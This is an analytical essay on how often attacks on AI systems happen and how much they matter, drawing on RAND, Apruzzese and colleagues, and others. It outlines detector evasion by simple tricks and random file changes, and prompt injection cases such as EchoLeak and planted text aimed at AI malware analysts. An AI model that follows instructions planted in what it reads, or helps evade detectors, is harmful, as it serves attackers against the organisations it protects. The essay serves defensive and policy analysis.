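In a study for the British foreign ministry, published on 29 September 2026, RAND examines how attacks on AI could affect relations between states. It recommends that governments treat these attacks as a risk to strategic stability (the conditions that keep rivals from starting or escalating a war) as well as a technical problem.

RAND researchers analysed five scenarios and found that allies and opponents will put less trust in British defence if they believe its military AI is easy to disrupt. This could happen without a successful attack. The study also finds that attacks on AI may favour attackers over defenders, and that cheap technology lets non-state groups take part. Some command and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally hit nuclear ones.

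Another finding is that a state may not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction. Some invented figures show how serious this can be. Suppose a recognition system fails in 2 per cent of missions without any interference and in 90 per cent of missions when an enemy attacks it, and that the enemy attacks one mission in a hundred. When the system fails, the probability that the enemy caused it is

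$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.31.$$

A government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If engineers reduced the ordinary failure rate to 0.1 per cent, the probability that a given failure was caused by an attack would rise to about 90 per cent. Making a system more reliable in normal use therefore makes attacks easier to recognise, even if it does nothing to stop them.

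RAND recommends that states agree on channels for talking to opponents, share information on incidents with allies, review serious incidents and keep fallback systems. These precautions are sensible at almost any level of risk. RAND's scenarios illustrate the range of possible consequences, but they can't show how likely each scenario is.

The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* gives two reasons to expect attackers to have an advantage: attacking a military AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training it, and making the system more resilient often reduces its performance. The difference in resources is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything takes fewer resources to destroy than to build. An attacker is more likely to compare the resources needed to fool the AI with those needed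 to reach the same goal another way.

### The case that attackers have easier means

The sceptical view is based on this comparison. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) was written by researchers from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or adversarial examples.

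Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a commercial detector that uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, which imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked at a few of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. For instance, a page that imitates Facebook might write the name in capitals, a change that people barely notice but that may stop a program from matching the logo.

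This sample consists of pages that made the detector uncertain. It would miss a very good attack, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless and no expert would look at it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title.

Real products also contain more than a model, so an attack on the model alone would leave the rest of the system in place. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attackers who make many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system's decision combines the results of several layers and arrives after a delay, so spammers may not learn which layer stopped them.

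Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which leaves out working time. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human work.

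A simple model shows when the sophisticated method pays. Let $F$ be the cost of preparing an attack, $N$ the number of pages that eventually get through, $c$ the cost of one attempt and $p$ its probability of success. The cost of each success is then

$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt costs one cent. Altering a logo by hand costs 20 dollars to prepare and works 5 per cent of the time, while an optimised attack costs 5,000 dollars to prepare and works half the time. The optimised attack becomes cheaper overall only after about 28,000 successes. If an AI agent could prepare the same attack for 200 dollars, it would become cheaper after 1,000 successes.

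The cost of preparing an attack therefore matters most. Konstantin Berlin of the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, says that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than the mathematical optimisation. Agents like those in *Claudini*, which improved published attack algorithms, could reduce this expense, so the 2023 finding may not hold for long.

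### Evasion without gradients

Two papers on intrusion detectors support the sceptics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states its conclusion in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally can't access the detector's gradients or query it, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Its claim that no real attacker has used gradients to evade a detector comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not from an independent search for incidents.

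The same paper describes the most practical attacks as simple changes to the traffic that require no knowledge of the model. This is a good reason not to buy an expensive countermeasure to gradient attacks, but it also means that people with very little skill may be able to evade a detector. Malware authors can do without gradients too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could change a file at random and keep whichever version does best.

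Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) argue in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* that an intruder who has already broken in has easier options than adversarial noise, such as changing the model's answer. They make this point about inputs in general, and RAND later made it about image files. They concluded that adversarial attacks did not yet justify much spending beyond ordinary security, but expected the threat to grow. Their argument doesn't apply to log entries or emails, which an attacker can write without breaking into anything.

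### No vulnerabilities new in kind

Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the consequences become more serious once commanders depend on AI. Her report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on interviews and a closed workshop, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist was a partner in the project.

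The experts expected an enemy to choose mostly blunt methods: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft and satellites, flooding the AI with misleading data that fits no pattern, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who found many methods of hiding objects impractical in the field. The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because staff fall for phishing and lose skills as they hand more tasks to machines.

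The workshop's ranking is a judgement by a selected group, and it doesn't measure what enemies do. Whether an attack is "new in kind" also depends on how the term is defined. Planting text for an agent can count as an old method because, like phishing an employee, it deceives a reader. But a company can train employees to phone a colleague before making an unusual payment, while an agent that reads thousands of messages an hour may follow the same false instruction every time it appears.

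Kunertova and RAND both expect that staff will find it hard to tell foreign interference from a system failure, and that this can lead to miscalculation. They differ more about escalation. Kunertova's workshop concluded that states respond to the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not the attack involved AI. RAND is more concerned with what happens when a state misunderstands the cause of a failure. Both could be right, since a government that responds only to damage still has to decide who caused it.

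### The case for extending ordinary cybersecurity

In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford research programme brought together security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss whether existing security procedures could cover AI. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report broad agreement that organisations should extend these procedures instead of inventing separate ones. They also saw no need to rewrite the laws against hacking.

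They describe two other obstacles besides the difficulty of predicting and patching weaknesses in a learned model. A weakness in one version of a model may be gone after the next update. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, someone may wear sunglasses to evade a face-recognition camera or to block the sun.

In an earlier thought experiment, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers that security staff use to track software flaws. The catalogue matters because US civilian agencies in practice have to patch only the flaws in it. Most of its entries concern a particular product, but Spring and colleagues considered including a flaw in a learning algorithm, which can affect every product that uses the algorithm.

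Proofpoint's exposed scores and EchoLeak both received CVE numbers. Ordinary procedures worked for both because each involved a named product, a supplier and a change that closed the route. But EchoLeak's number covers only Copilot, and fixing Copilot did not remove the underlying weakness, which is that a model may follow instructions in the text it reads. The same weakness affected ChatGPT in ShadowLeak.

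Security staff already limit what each employee's account can do, because they can't stop every employee from opening a malicious attachment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly recommends treating the security of a system as separate from the robustness of the model inside it. The limits that Koutidis and colleagues put on their agent follow this principle.

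The workshop's participants believed that attacks had so far occurred mostly in research, though there was some evidence of real ones. They expected more wherever criminals could make money, or a state could gain an advantage, by defeating a model. They also warned that the many easier flaws in ordinary software were no reason to postpone work on AI security. The sceptics mostly argue about which method an attacker will choose today, but a ministry that buys a recognition system has to use it for many years.

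### What attackers have done

Reports about AI and security often mix attacks on AI systems with attacks on any system in which the attacker uses AI. The term "adversarial AI" can refer to either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* from September 2026, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI", uses it to mean AI used by attackers.

Most of what Google reports belongs to this second subject. According to enikos.gr's *Google* (2026), the company warned in November that attackers use language models to scan software updates, work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that these attacks exploit unfixed flaws much faster and on a larger scale, but don't rely on new methods. The victims need not use any AI themselves. AI agents also carried out the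 break-in at Hugging Face in July.

Google reported seeing no state-backed hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products in late 2025, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. It did find frequent attempts to copy models, which it attributed to companies and researchers, and it blocked more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce the reasoning of its own model, Gemini.

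This finding is consistent with the reports by ESET and SentinelLABS that state-aligned groups put text meant for AI analysts into their malware. Those groups targeted whatever tool a defender might use to examine a file, so Google would not necessarily see such an attempt.

By September 2026, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) described a move from direct prompts to indirect prompt injection and compromised AI components. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, sees many real break-ins, but its report also draws on tests that customers ordered. When its own red team uses a method successfully, that shows the method can work but isn't evidence that attackers have used it.

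Attackers have got further with some of these methods than with others. Criminals regularly evade spam and phishing detectors. Attackers have distributed malicious software packages, and companies report large-scale copying of language models. Several pieces of real malware contain planted text, but the people who found them don't report that the text hid an intrusion. There is no public case of an enemy using an adversarial patch in war, of a hidden backdoor in a leading language model, or of an insider extracting secrets from a model trained on classified data.

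### Why few reports can mean several things

Surveys of people who work with machine learning give a similar but less detailed picture. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) interviewed practitioners and found evidence of partly automated fraud against their systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded that such incidents were less common than ordinary security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. The last two findings are compatible, because attacks can be rarer than ordinary security incidents and still more common than practitioners think.

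The surveys of practitioners also share a weakness, since people can't report attacks they don't recognise. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems, and that some organisations left this to their suppliers. If a company has a 5 per cent chance of recognising each successful attack and suffers 20 of them, the chance that it has none to report is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

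These surveys also predate the security agents of 2026. An office that used a model to sort pictures in 2021 had little reason to worry about text hidden in an email.

The lack of investment in countermeasures doesn't show how much attackers use these methods either. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini (2024) said that a decade of research had had little practical impact, and that the largest models used neither adversarial training nor differential privacy. Developers may have left these out because they saw no attacks, but the countermeasures also reduced accuracy or increased computing time, and often didn't work.

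On this evidence, the sceptics are right about gradient-based attacks and, so far, about adversarial patches on the battlefield. But by their reasoning, attackers who choose the easiest method that works will choose planted text, because it takes almost no resources and no mathematics. RAND's concern about credibility and confused signals is plausible, but it rests on scenarios, not incidents. The cybersecurity approach fits the known cases best, as long as nobody expects a software patch to remove the weakness.

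### Whether defenders gain more than they lose

An AI system that attackers can fool may still be worth having. A detector that misses some disguised malware can catch thousands of ordinary samples that no person would have time to examine. The value of such a system depends on whether it replaces an older safeguard or is added to it.

Suppose the older system misses a share $m_0$ of intrusions. The AI misses $m_1$ of those in which the attacker ignores it and $m_2$ of those in which he sets out to fool it. If a share $q$ of attackers try to fool it, replacing the old system reduces the number of missed intrusions as long as

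$$q < \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_2 - m_1}.$$

With invented values of 30, 10 and 60 per cent, the AI is better as long as fewer than 40 per cent of attackers target it. The share of attackers who target it is likely to rise as more organisations install the same product.

If the organisation keeps the old system alongside the AI and investigates an alert from either, an attacker who fools the AI gains nothing new. This holds only if the AI can't close the old system's alerts and the staff who run the old system keep their skills. For the same reason, Kunertova wants NATO to practise with backup systems for passing on information. An army can apply the rule to photographs by letting software flag pictures for analysts but not discard the rest, as long as there are enough analysts to look at some of the unflagged ones.

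The benefit of detectors that only add alerts probably outweighs the added exposure to attack. Agents that can disable accounts or disconnect computers are harder to judge because they can cause damage that a detector can't, and nobody has published figures that would justify the same conclusion about them. Hugging Face estimated that AI cut its analysis from days to hours, but that estimate covers only the benefit, and only in one investigation.

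A trial could measure both the benefits and the harms of using the AI. An organisation with many similar offices could give the AI to half of them, chosen at random, and have a red team stage harmless intrusions in all of them. Some intrusions would contain disguises or planted text aimed at the AI. The testers would record how many intrusions each office missed, how long detection took, how many false alarms the staff handled and what damage the AI's own actions would have caused.

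Such a trial would need only about 60 intrusions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 10 per cent in the share of intrusions missed, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if several took place in the same office, since staff there would learn from the first.

A trial can't measure $q$, the share of real attackers who target the AI. That number has to come from incident reports, which both RAND and Musser and colleagues want organisations to share. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research into how investigators can recognise adversarial examples after an attack. An investigator needs the exact input, the model's output and a copy of the version that produced it. If the supplier has since replaced the model on its own servers, the organisation may no longer be able to find out whether somebody fooled the model or it made a mistake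 on its own.
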